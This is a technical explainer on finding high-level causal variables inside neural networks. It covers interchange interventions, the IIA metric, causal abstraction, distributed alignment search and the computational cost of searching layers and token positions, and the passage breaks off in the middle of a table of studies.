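# Locating High-Level Causal Variables Inside Neural Networks

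## Causal models, activations and interchange interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps. Training sets the details of these steps, so nobody designs them individually. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe the steps in human terms, including which intermediate quantities a network computes and how it uses them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know, in one sense, every causal fact about a deep learning model, because they can account for all its behaviour in terms of weights and activations. Researchers still lack a shorter account that is also true.

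One way to get a shorter account is to guess an algorithm for the task and check whether the network uses it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates the check with the sum 17 + 25. A schoolchild adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. If a language model does the same, some part of its internal state represents the carry. Replacing that part with its counterpart from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should then change the answer from 42 to 32. Researchers first have to find the right part, which takes the most work.

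### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which process these vectors through a stack of layers. For each token position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the position's current vector. The vector updated in this way at each position is called the residual stream. Its value after a particular layer, on a particular input, is an activation vector.

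Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of the experiments on this problem, has 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's prediction for the next token.

A site is a place in the network where a researcher can intervene, defined by a layer, a token position, and a set of coordinates or directions there. For example, the whole vector at the last token after layer 17 is one site, and its first 256 coordinates are another.

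### A causal model for a multiple-choice question

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a constant and letting all the other rules run as before. A causal model is high-level when its variables are concepts that a person would name and the model is a hypothesis about what happens inside some more detailed system.

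A multiple-choice question about colours illustrates this well. Mueller and colleagues assembled 260 such questions for their benchmark, and Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) generated 10,000 in the same format for *PLOT*, a paper on a faster way to search for sites. One of these questions states that a banana is yellow, asks what colour a banana is, and offers "A. red B. blue C. yellow D. green". The correct continuation is C. Since the prompt supplies the fact, the question tests whether the model can pick out the right option, and a model could do this without having learned anything about bananas.

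Both papers hypothesise the same two-step algorithm. Find which option has the right colour, then look up the letter beside it:

$$\text{position} = \text{the } i \text{ with } \text{colour}_i = \text{queried colour}, \qquad \text{letter} = \text{symbol}_{\text{position}}$$

The two variables are the answer position, which is a number from 1 to 4, and the answer letter. Chang and colleagues write them as AP and AT, and in MIB they are X_Order and O_Answer. On the banana question, the position is 3 and the letter is C.

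This guess about the network could be wrong. A network could answer every question correctly without representing position, for example by tying each colour to the letter next to it and going straight from "yellow" to C. Accuracy on the questions cannot distinguish that network from one that counts to the third option.

### The same swap on both sides

An interchange intervention can separate them. It runs a model on one input, the base, while setting a variable to the value it takes on another input, the source, which some papers call the counterfactual. Let the base be the banana question above and the source be the same question with the options "H. green T. yellow P. red X. blue". On the source, the answer position is 2 and the answer letter is T.

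With no intervention, the causal model outputs C. Setting the position to 2 and running the rest of the model on the base gives B, the second letter in the base's list. Setting the letter to T gives T, even though T is not among the base's options, because no later step changes the letter.

A researcher runs the network on the source and saves the activations at a candidate site. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the activations at that site with the saved ones, lets the later layers finish, and reads the next token. If the token is B, the site behaved like the answer position. If it is T, the site behaved like the answer letter. A C means that the swap didn't change the answer, and any other token, such as D or X, fits neither hypothesis. One swap on one pair of inputs tests both hypotheses because they predict different letters.

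It takes the right source to do this. Chang and colleagues follow Mueller and colleagues in using three kinds, which for the banana question come out as follows:

| Options in the source | What changed | Source's own answer | Output if the position is swapped | Output if the letter is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. green B. yellow C. red D. blue | Order of the colours | B | B | B |
| H. red T. blue P. yellow X. green | Letters | P | C | P |
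| H. green T. yellow P. red X. blue | Both | T | B | T |

When the source only reorders the colours, both variables predict B, so an output of B does not distinguish between them. When it only changes the letters, the two predictions differ, but the position variable predicts C, which is also the output if the swap has no effect. Only the source with both changes gives a different letter for each variable and for a swap with no effect.

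On the network's side, the site will often be a part of the activation vector, and the rest has to stay as it was. Chang and colleagues write the swap as

$$h \leftarrow h(b) + WW^{\top}\big(h(s) - h(b)\big)$$

where $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ are the activation vectors on the base and the source, and the columns of $W$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the site. Multiplying by $WW^{\top}$ keeps the part of the difference that lies along the site's directions and discards everything else. If the columns pick out ordinary coordinates, the formula amounts to copying those numbers across.

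Directions matter because nothing in training forces a network to keep one quantity per coordinate. Geiger and colleagues give a toy case in which two neurons hold two binary values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, rotated by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

Both values can be recovered from the pair of neurons, but each neuron mixes the two. Suppose the base has (1, 1) and the source has (0, 1). A clean swap of $x_1$ should then give (0, 1). Copying only the first neuron and then undoing the rotation gives about (0.12, 0.68). The value $x_1$ has nearly flipped, but $x_2$ has dropped by about a third even though it was 1 in both inputs. Swapping along the direction (0.94, −0.34) gives exactly (0, 1). A researcher who tried only single neurons would find two poor sites and might wrongly conclude that the network does not represent $x_1$.

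A handle specifies which sites to change, and how strongly, to intervene on one variable. The simplest handle has one site, where the swap copies the source's value exactly. Chang and colleagues also allow several sites and multiply the change by a strength factor. At a single site, a factor of 1 reproduces the source's value and a larger factor overshoots it. They tried factors from 0.5 to 30 in their multiple-choice experiments.

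### Interchange intervention accuracy

A single pair can come out right by luck, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs and count. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network after its swap gives the output that the causal model gives after its own:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{network}(b_t;\ \text{handle applied with } s_t) = \text{causal model}(b_t;\ Z \leftarrow Z(s_t))\,\big]$$

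Here $Z$ is the variable under test, $b_t$ and $s_t$ are the base and source of pair $t$, and the bracket is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

Papers define agreement differently. Chang and colleagues take the token with the highest logit and require it to match the predicted letter exactly, after stripping spaces and ignoring case. They report that the MIB procedure accepts any continuation in which the expected letter appears after a space, which they consider too relaxed. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same task and network.

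Both groups also discard pairs on which the network gets the base or the source wrong without any intervention. This is sensible because the hypothesis concerns how the network reaches right answers, but it changes the mix of pairs. Mueller and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B answered every question correctly when only the colours were reordered, 74% when the letters were new as well, and 70% when only the letters were new. The filter therefore removes mostly pairs with new letters, so pairs with only the colours reordered make up a larger share of the rest. The two hypotheses predict the same output on those colour-only pairs.

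The mix of pairs matters a great deal. For a given variable, a pair is sensitive if its source changes the variable's value and invariant if it doesn't. In the table, the source that changes only the letters forms an invariant pair for the answer position (it is 3 in both) and a sensitive pair for the answer letter. The causal model predicts that the swap changes nothing on an invariant pair.

A handle that does nothing scores 90% IIA on a test set of 1,000 pairs if 900 of them are invariant. It always leaves the base's answer in place, which is the predicted output on all 900 invariant pairs and none of the 100 sensitive ones. Scored separately, the same handle gets 100% on invariant pairs and 0% on sensitive pairs, which makes it clear that it hasn't located the variable. Chang and colleagues object that earlier work pooled the two kinds.

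Pooling the two kinds of prompts in equal parts only partly helps. Mueller and colleagues do something close to this in a task on facts about cities, where the output should change for half the prompts and not for the rest. The score of a handle that does nothing then falls to 50%. But a handle could score 75% by moving the variable only half the time and never disturbing anything else, or by always moving the variable but also wrongly changing the output in half the cases where it should have had no effect. The pooled score doesn't distinguish these faults, which need different remedies.

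Testing only on sensitive pairs can also miss a wrong handle. For example, a handle that copies the answer letter might be mistaken for one on the answer position. On pairs with reordered colours it produces the right output, as the first row of the table shows. On pairs with both changes it produces T where the position hypothesis predicts B. If the test set has equal numbers of each, the wrong handle scores 50%. Invariant pairs, with new letters and the old order, would expose the mistake, because the handle would output P every time the prediction was C. Chang and colleagues score both sensitive and invariant pairs on their two smaller tasks, but their multiple-choice test sets consist of 200 sensitive pairs for each variable, so an answer-position score of 50% there is weak evidence of a handle on the answer position.

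### What causal abstraction requires

The underlying claim is that the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues define this precisely in two stages.

The causal model is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention in a chosen class, intervening on the network and then translating its state into high-level values gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the causal model. In symbols,

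$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{N}_{I})\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the causal model, $I$ an intervention on the network, $\tau$ the translation of states, $\omega$ the translation of interventions, and Solve returns the values that all the variables settle on. A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation whose translation works variable by variable, so that each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, overlapping with no other group, and its own function from their values to its values. Low-level variables outside every group drop out of the account. For quantities stored along tilted directions, as in the 20-degree example, a researcher first rewrites the network in rotated coordinates and then forms the groups.

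For the banana question, a constructive abstraction would include a function that takes the activations at the position site and returns 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the equation would have to hold under every intervention in the class. IIA is a much weaker test. A handle can write a value into the network, but Chang and colleagues state explicitly that it does not provide a way to read one out. IIA also compares only final outputs, whereas the equation compares every variable, and it is measured on only a sample of pairs. If a handle gets all 200 test pairs right, its failure rate on pairs drawn the same way could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result puts no bound on the failure rate for pairs drawn differently, such as those from the ten-option versions of the task that Mueller and colleagues also built.

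So a high IIA is evidence for the abstraction but not proof, even setting aside the false positives that a sufficiently flexible search can produce. Geiger and colleagues accommodate such evidence with approximate transformation, which replaces the equation with a number. Computing that number requires a measure of the distance between two outcomes, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. They use IIA to quantify abstraction in this graded sense, so a score of 0.9 means little unless we know which pairs produced it.

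The score also evaluates only one variable at a time. Mueller and colleagues point out that their metric tests whether the variable lines up with the representation, so the rest of the causal model could differ from the hypothesis without affecting the score. In their version of the multiple-choice model, the rule for the answer position is just a lookup table from prompts to numbers. A perfect score for that variable would not explain how the network finds the yellow option.

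## Why the site is unknown and how many candidates there are

The causal model for the banana question contains a variable with the value 3. The causal model has no layers, tokens or neurons, so it doesn't show where in Gemma-2-2B to look for that value. The network's designers don't know where it is, and there are far too many possible places to test them all.

### Why a causal model gives no location

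Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the right answers, but nothing in this process ties an intermediate quantity to a particular place. In a simple network, a researcher could exchange two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, without changing any output. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion equivalent arrangements, and the random starting weights influence which one training produces.

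Researchers can choose where a network represents a variable if they train it to do so. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes interchange intervention training, which penalises a network whenever a swap at a chosen site fails to have the effect that the causal model predicts. The experiments trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer, on a language task and assigned one variable to a chosen layer. When that layer was layer 6 or later, both task accuracy and interchange accuracy were nearly perfect, but assigning the variable to the first few layers hurt task performance. A BERT trained on extra examples instead did the task very well but had very low interchange accuracy at the chosen sites. Good task performance therefore didn't ensure that the variable was where the researchers wanted it, and most networks that people want to interpret have had only ordinary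 training.

A variable may also have a distributed representation, in which it corresponds to a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in several patterns. The idea goes back to work by Paul Smolensky, David Rumelhart and James McClelland in 1986. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how such a representation can mislead a search. Its network correctly computes "p and q" on all four inputs, using two hidden neurons that mix the inputs at the same 20-degree tilt as the earlier pair. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping p should change the output from "false" to "true". Copying either neuron alone leaves the output at "false", but swapping along the tilted direction changes it to "true".

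Information also persists and changes across layers. Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream, so a quantity that one layer writes can remain there for many layers, and there may be no single correct layer to find. When Chang and colleagues repeated their search on Gemma-2-2B with five random seeds, it selected layer 17 for the answer position three times and layer 19 twice. For the answer letter, it selected layer 24 every time, but a more exhaustive search selected layer 20 in one run, and the two searches had almost the same average accuracy on that variable.

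Earlier layers can also hold part of a variable. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens in the prompt. They looked for the formula's final value and found a nearly perfect site at the last token and a weaker one at token 77, layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. Swaps at the weaker site worked mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false, which makes the final value equal to C. A site that tracked only C would produce this pattern, so a site can score fairly well while holding only one of the values used to compute the variable.

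The position of the relevant token can also change between questions. If a swap works at the eleventh token of the banana question, it may not work at the eleventh token of a question about a fire engine, because the longer name shifts the tokens after it. Even with the same wording, the letter beside the right colour is at a different position when the correct option is second instead of third. Mueller and colleagues therefore let researchers specify a rule, such as "the letter of the correct option", instead of a token number, though this helps only if the researcher thinks of the right rule.

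Two variables can share one vector. In the task on facts about cities, the vector at the city's last token may encode the country, continent and language. Suppose the prompt asks which continent Paris is on, and a researcher uses Tokyo as the source to change only the country. The causal model predicts that the answer stays Europe, but replacing the whole vector is likely to change it to Asia. Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, whole-vector swaps averaged between 45% and 49% on the three variables, slightly worse than leaving the vector unchanged.

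Conversely, one variable can be spread across several vectors. Mueller and colleagues studied how GPT-2-small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They looked at four attention heads, which are parts of a layer that move information between tokens. One variable records which name is the subject of the sentence, and another records where that name appears. The best assignment of whole heads put the position variable in two heads of layer 7 and one of layer 8, and the name variable in a different head of layer 8. Choosing directions within the heads worked even better. A search that considers one layer at a time would miss part of the position variable.

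Finally, the variable may not exist in the network. "(A and B) or C" is logically equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)", so a network can compute the second version and give the same answers without ever needing the value of "A and B". Li and colleagues found a nearly perfect site for "A and B", which is evidence that their network computes the first version. A failed search, such as the one for the carry in two-digit addition, is harder to interpret because the variable could be absent or could be at a site nobody tried.

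### Counting the candidates

The smallest network that Chang and colleagues studied takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning both equal or both unequal. It has three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Gemma-2-2B, with its 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, offers far more places to look. The number of candidates in either network depends mainly on what the researcher counts as a site:

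| Network | What counts as a site | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 16 neurons | One neuron | 48 |
| | Any set of neurons within one layer | about 197,000 |
| | Any set of neurons | 2^48, about 280 trillion |
| Gemma-2-2B, 50-token prompt | One whole residual-stream vector | 1,300 |
| | One block of 256 coordinates | 11,700 |
| | Any set of coordinates within one vector | about 10^697 |
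| | Any subspace of one vector | infinite |

Testing every set of neurons in the small network for one variable would take almost 9,000 years at a thousand candidates per second. If the researcher tests two variables together, using a separate set of neurons for each, every neuron can belong to the first set, the second or neither, which gives 3^48 possibilities, or about 8 × 10^22.

The subspaces in the last row of the table can't be listed, because there are infinitely many of them. Even in two dimensions, where a direction is just an angle, there are infinitely many angles between 20 and 21 degrees. Specifying a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space takes $k(d-k)$ continuous numbers. A Gemma-2-2B vector has 2,304 dimensions, so specifying a 32-dimensional subspace takes 32 × 2,272, or 72,704 numbers. But subspaces, unlike sets of neurons, can be adjusted gradually, and a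 slightly different angle usually has a slightly different effect. An algorithm can therefore start from a poor subspace and improve it in small steps, although it has to do this separately at each layer and token it considers.

### Testing alignments one by one

The first approach was to limit the candidate sites and test each one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied it to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from a template with slots for quantifiers, adjectives, nouns, a negation, an adverb and a verb. One contradictory pair is "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". Padding filled the empty slots, so each kind of word appeared at the same token position in every sentence.

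The hypothesised algorithm is a tree that compares matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into relations between phrases, and continues up to the relation between the whole sentences. One variable is the relation between the two object noun phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea". The researchers tested 14 such variables separately, each with a simplified causal model that computed only that relation as an intermediate step.

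A BERT model further trained on the task scored 88.5% on the test set, while a bidirectional LSTM, an older design that reads the sentence in both directions, scored 46.3%. The question was whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree.

Geiger and colleagues wrote that any location could in principle be the right one and that testing them all would be "intractable". For each variable, they chose a short list of locations above the words it concerns. For a relation between two adjectives, they tried the vectors above those adjectives. For the object noun phrases, they tried the vectors above both nouns and both adjectives. In BERT, they also tried the vectors above the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of the sentences, and they tested 11 of the 12 layers. Each swap replaced a whole vector.

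At each site they took 1,000 examples that the network got right and tried every ordered pair of them, a million swaps. They then built a graph of the examples, linking two if swaps in both directions gave the predicted output. The score for a site was the size of the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. Within such a group, the causal model correctly predicts every swap. This score is stricter than an average over pairs, because one bad swap keeps two examples out of the same group. It is also lenient, because the group needed to contain at least one pair whose swap should change the output but no more than that, so a large group could consist mostly of pairs whose swaps should leave it unchanged.

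For almost all the variables, the causal model held in BERT on a substantial share of the 1,000 examples, while in the LSTM it held on much smaller groups of examples. The best site for the relation between the object noun phrases was at layer 4, above the adjective in the first sentence. This is surprising because the relation involves four words across two sentences, and nothing in the causal model was a reason to prefer the position above the adjective to those above the other three words.

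The researchers also tried to find sites with probes, which take less computation than swaps. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a variable's value from a vector, without any intervention. Their probes could predict the noun-phrase relation at nearly every location they considered, while swaps worked at only a few, so the probes did little to narrow the search. To show how a probe can succeed where a swap fails, they constructed a network that adds three numbers and has one neuron holding the sum of the first two. A probe predicts that sum perfectly from the neuron, but the neuron's connection to the output has weight zero, so swapping its value doesn't change the output.

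The interventions took 154 experiments, one for each variable and layer, at an average of 1.15 hours each, or about 177 hours of computing. This was for one small transformer, with tokens picked by hand and no search over coordinates. Much of that time was spent running a million pairs per site. With 200 pairs, testing all 1,300 whole vectors in the Gemma-2-2B example would take 260,000 runs per variable, which is manageable. Searching inside the vectors takes far more. If a researcher divides each vector into 72 blocks of 32 coordinates and counts any two blocks from the same vector as a candidate, there are 3.3 million candidates, and testing each with 200 pairs would take about 660 million runs. Even this search would miss most tilted directions.

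Restricting the list can exclude the best site. If BERT had stored the noun-phrase relation at the verb, the 2021 search would have missed it. Four years later, Mueller and colleagues still picked tokens by hand. For multiple-choice questions, they searched every layer at two tokens, the last one and the letter of the correct option.

### Which vector, which directions and how many

Locating a variable requires answering three questions: which layer and token to look at, which directions matter in the vector there, and how many of them to swap. The 2021 search varied only the layer and token and always swapped every direction.

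Later work often separates the choice of vector from the choice of coordinates within it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Entrants submitted a location and a featurizer, which is a function that rewrites a vector in new coordinates, for example by rotating it. Entries that used non-linear functions during training improved results substantially. This suggests that some variables do not lie along straight directions, which would make the space of candidates even larger.

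The number of directions matters because swapping too few may change the variable only partly, and swapping too many can change other variables too. The layer doesn't determine this number. In one run on the answer position, two of Chang and colleagues' searches selected layer 17, but one used 32 directions and the other 256. Researchers usually try a list of values, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a method that learns the number together with the directions.

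These questions can't be answered one at a time, starting with the layer, because the answers depend on each other. For the answer position in Gemma-2-2B, Mueller and colleagues' whole-vector swaps averaged 44% across layers, while swaps along learned directions averaged 77%. At some layers, then, swapping the whole vector must score much lower than swapping only the right part. A search that ranks layers by whole-vector swaps could discard a good layer before testing any directions within it.

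## Distributed alignment search and the cost of running it at every site

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper on distributed representations, is a way to search the infinitely many subspaces at each site. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a number of directions, $k$. DAS starts with an arbitrary set of $k$ directions there and improves it by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each adjustable number would affect an error score, then changes all the numbers slightly to lower the score.

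### How DAS learns a rotation

Suppose a researcher is looking for the answer position in the banana question and has picked the last token after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, with $k = 32$. Training repeats these steps over many base and source pairs:

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and save the 2,304 numbers at the site from each run.
2. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates a vector without stretching it.
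3. Replace the first 32 numbers of the rotated base with the first 32 of the rotated source.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the remaining layers finish.
5. Work out the answer that the causal model gives when its answer position takes the source's value.
6. Compare this answer with the network's output, and adjust $R$ to bring the two closer.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h \leftarrow R^{\top}\big(m \odot R\,h(s) + (1-m) \odot R\,h(b)\big)$$

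where $m$ is a list of $k$ ones followed by zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. This is the same swap as in the earlier formula with $W$, whose columns are now the first $k$ rows of $R$. DAS learns $W$, whereas a search over neurons can only choose coordinates for it.

The comparison in step 6 uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the causal model's answer. If the causal model predicts B and the network gives B a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. IIA is no use for training because it changes only when an answer flips, so it doesn't show which small changes help.

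DAS trains only $R$ and leaves the network frozen, so any success has to come from weights the network already had. Interchange intervention training, described earlier, uses a similar objective to change the network itself, which puts a variable where the researcher wants it. After training $R$, the researcher usually measures IIA on pairs not used in training.

One rotation can serve several variables, each with its own block of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remaining coordinates as a space for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that variables not lying along straight directions would need a non-linear function in place of $R$.

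### Searching for one angle

With two neurons and $k = 1$, the whole search comes down to one angle. The two-neuron network for "p and q" from the last section computes

$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q, \qquad \text{score} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

and answers "true" when the score is above zero. There are four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source. When a researcher swaps p, the causal model predicts "true" if p is 1 in the source and q is 1 in the base. The results for four directions are:

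| Angle of the swapped direction | What the swap copies | Pairs with the predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | The first neuron | 15 of 16 |
| 20° | The value of p | 16 of 16 |
| 45° | The sum of the two neurons | 12 of 16 |
| 90° | The second neuron | 11 of 16 |

Making no swap gets 12 pairs right, so swapping the second neuron does worse than leaving the network unchanged. Swapping the first neuron fails only on the pair from the last section, where it raises the score from −1.20 to −0.26, which isn't enough to change the answer. At 45 degrees, the swap copies the source's entire answer, because the score depends only on the sum of the two neurons.

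If DAS starts at 45 degrees, the loss can guide it to a better angle. For the pair with base (1, 1) and source (1, 0), the answer should stay "true". The score after the swap is −0.52 at 45 degrees, −0.16 at 30 degrees and 0.08 at 20 degrees. The answer is still wrong at 30 degrees, but the score is higher than at 45 degrees, so the cross-entropy is lower.

Any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees gets all 16 pairs right. So even in two dimensions, perfect IIA on every possible pair narrows down the direction but does not determine it exactly.

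### Hierarchical equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on hierarchical equality, the last section's task of comparing two pairs of objects, which psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the answer is "true" when

$$(w = x) = (y = z)$$

holds. A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are both "true", while A, B, C, C is "false". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the left pair is equal and another for whether the right pair is. The network represents each object by a random vector and has three hidden layers. It answered every test question correctly, including questions about objects it hadn't met in training.

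With 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached 100% IIA at the first hidden layer when it used eight directions for each variable, 97% with two, and 88% with one. DAS can't make up for the wrong layer, though. Its best score was 57% at the second layer and 50% at the third, probably because the network has already combined the two relations by then.

Geiger and colleagues compared DAS with two ways of assigning whole neurons to variables. The best block of adjacent neurons in the first layer scored 60%. When they replaced the learned rotation with a close match that used only whole neurons, it scored 73%. These baselines are rather weak. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for the right ones to be adjacent, and the block search tried only 32 candidates. Chang and colleagues later got about 99% on the same task with weighted sets of individual neurons. Some of the gap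 between DAS and these baselines therefore comes from how Geiger and colleagues searched over neurons, and a rotation may not be necessary for this task.

Trying 32 blocks in one layer took 31 seconds, and DAS took 502 seconds. The researchers estimated that trying every set of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would have taken 19 years.

They also tested a causal model whose only variable was the identity of the first object, and it scored between 49% and 55%. To check whether the subspace for the left pair's equality contained the first object's identity, they trained a second rotation inside it, which scored about 51%. The subspace seems to hold the equality relation rather than the objects that the network compared. All these scores are the best of three attempts and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotations, but a matrix of at most 32 by 32 had little capacity to memorise 640,000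 pairs.

The other experiment used BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail "The people are not playing instruments". The causal model has one variable for whether there is a negation and one for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second. DAS reached 100% IIA at layer 9 with 256 directions for each variable.

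Here, by contrast, the second rotation found a smaller subspace for the identity of one word inside the subspace for word entailment, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT was storing the two words side by side and had not yet computed the relation between them. The baseline scores are less reliable, because the paper prints the same nine scores for the block search on this task as on hierarchical equality, which looks like a copying error.

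### Learning the number of directions

Trying a list of values for $k$, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does, means training a separate rotation for each. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, trying every value would take 1,024 training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out in *Interpretability at Scale* that trying only some values could miss real structure. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns $k$ instead.

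It does this by making the boundary of the swapped block gradual. For one variable whose block starts at the first coordinate, the share of coordinate $i$ that comes from the source is approximately

$$m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b-i)/\beta}}$$

where $b$ is the boundary and $\beta$ sets how gradual it is. The ones and zeros in $m$ have become fractions. With more variables, each gets the stretch between two boundaries, and the method multiplies two such curves.

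Training starts with $\beta = 50$. A coordinate 50 places inside the boundary then takes 73% of its value from the source, and one 50 places outside takes 27%. A small shift in the boundary changes every share slightly, so gradient descent can adjust $b$ just as it adjusts $R$. By the end of training, $\beta$ has fallen to 0.1, and a coordinate one place inside the boundary takes over 99.99% of its value from the source. For testing, the researchers round every share to 0 or 1.

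They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The prompt asks the model to say yes only if an item costs between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gives a price. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly. The researchers tested four causal models, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

- One variable for whether the price is above the lower limit scored up to 90% IIA.
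- Two variables, one for each limit, scored up to 86%.
- A variable for the midpoint between the limits scored up to 70%.
- A variable for the pair of limits as a whole scored up to 72%.

A random rotation scored about 50% on the first two models and about 60% on the others, so the gap between the good and bad hypotheses is larger than it looks. For the two good hypotheses, token 75 scored higher than any earlier token, scores fell at tokens 76 to 79, and they were high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca finishes comparing the price with the limits around token 75 and layer 10, then copies the results to the last token before answering. At token 75 and layer 10, the model with two variables scored 83%, compared with 53% for a random rotation.

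Where training found a variable, its block usually shrank to between 5% and 10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 directions. The rotations also worked on new prompts. A rotation trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars scored 95% when the researchers changed the limits to 2.51 and 5.51. This transfer strengthens the evidence, and it also saves computation because a researcher can reuse a rotation instead of training a new one for every prompt.

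Boundless DAS still needs a separate training run for each layer and token. Wu and colleagues write that the computation required grows with the number of variables times the width of the vector for DAS, but only with the number of variables for Boundless DAS. Neither expression includes the number of sites. Each run took about an hour and a half on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and all the experiments together took roughly two weeks on 16 of them. The researchers tried only seven of the 32 layers: 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. With three random starts per site, those seven layers took about 31.5 GPU-hours for each token and hypothesis, and all 32 would have taken about 144.

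Combining several tokens into one large site wouldn't avoid the problem. Ten of Alpaca's vectors together have 40,960 numbers, so the rotation matrix would have about 1.7 billion entries. Wu and colleagues say training it would need more memory than an A100 has.

### Counting the rotations

Chang and colleagues ran ordinary DAS over complete grids of layers and sizes as a comparison for their own method, and reported how long it took. Each combination of variable, site and size needs its own rotation. Their binary addition task uses a small recurrent network that reads two 4-bit numbers one pair of bits at a time and updates a state of 16 numbers after each pair. The variables are the three internal carries.

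| Task | Variables | Sites | Sizes | Rotations | Total time | Average per rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 2 | 3 layers | 16 | 96 | 184 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Binary addition | 3 | 4 time steps | 5 | 60 | 55 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 26 layers, last token only | 10 | 520 | 509.6 minutes | 59 seconds |

The two small searches finished in minutes or less on a laptop. The multiple-choice search took eight and a half hours on an A40, another data-centre GPU. It trained five times as many rotations as the hierarchical equality search, but most of the extra time came from the rotations themselves, which each took about 30 times as long even on much faster hardware. Every training step runs a language model with billions of parameters, and the rotation matrix has 5.3 million entries instead of 256.

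Eight and a half hours is affordable, but it covers only one token position. Two positions would take about 17 hours. If each rotation took as long as before, all 50 positions of a typical prompt would need

$$2 \times 26 \times 50 \times 10 = 26{,}000$$

rotations and nearly 18 days. Chang and colleagues' five random seeds would bring the total to about 88 days. A laboratory could divide the work among many GPUs, because the rotations don't depend on each other, but this shortens the wait without reducing the amount of computing.

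Boundless DAS would need less computation because it removes the factor of ten for sizes, leaving 2,600 runs, though each may take longer because it also has to learn the boundary. Larger networks need more computation because they have more layers, each run takes longer, and the rotation matrix grows with the square of the vector's width. For BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues estimate that the matrix would have 205 million entries per site.

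A researcher can safely skip some positions. The banana question and its sources are identical up to the first option, and no vector depends on later tokens, so the vectors before that point are also identical and swapping them has no effect. Any position from the first option onwards could matter.

### Thinning the grid by hand

In practice, researchers leave most of the grid out. They choose layers at regular intervals, or tokens where they expect the variable to be:

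| Study | Network | Layers tried | Tokens tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | 7, 9 and 11 | The special token that BERT uses to classify the input |
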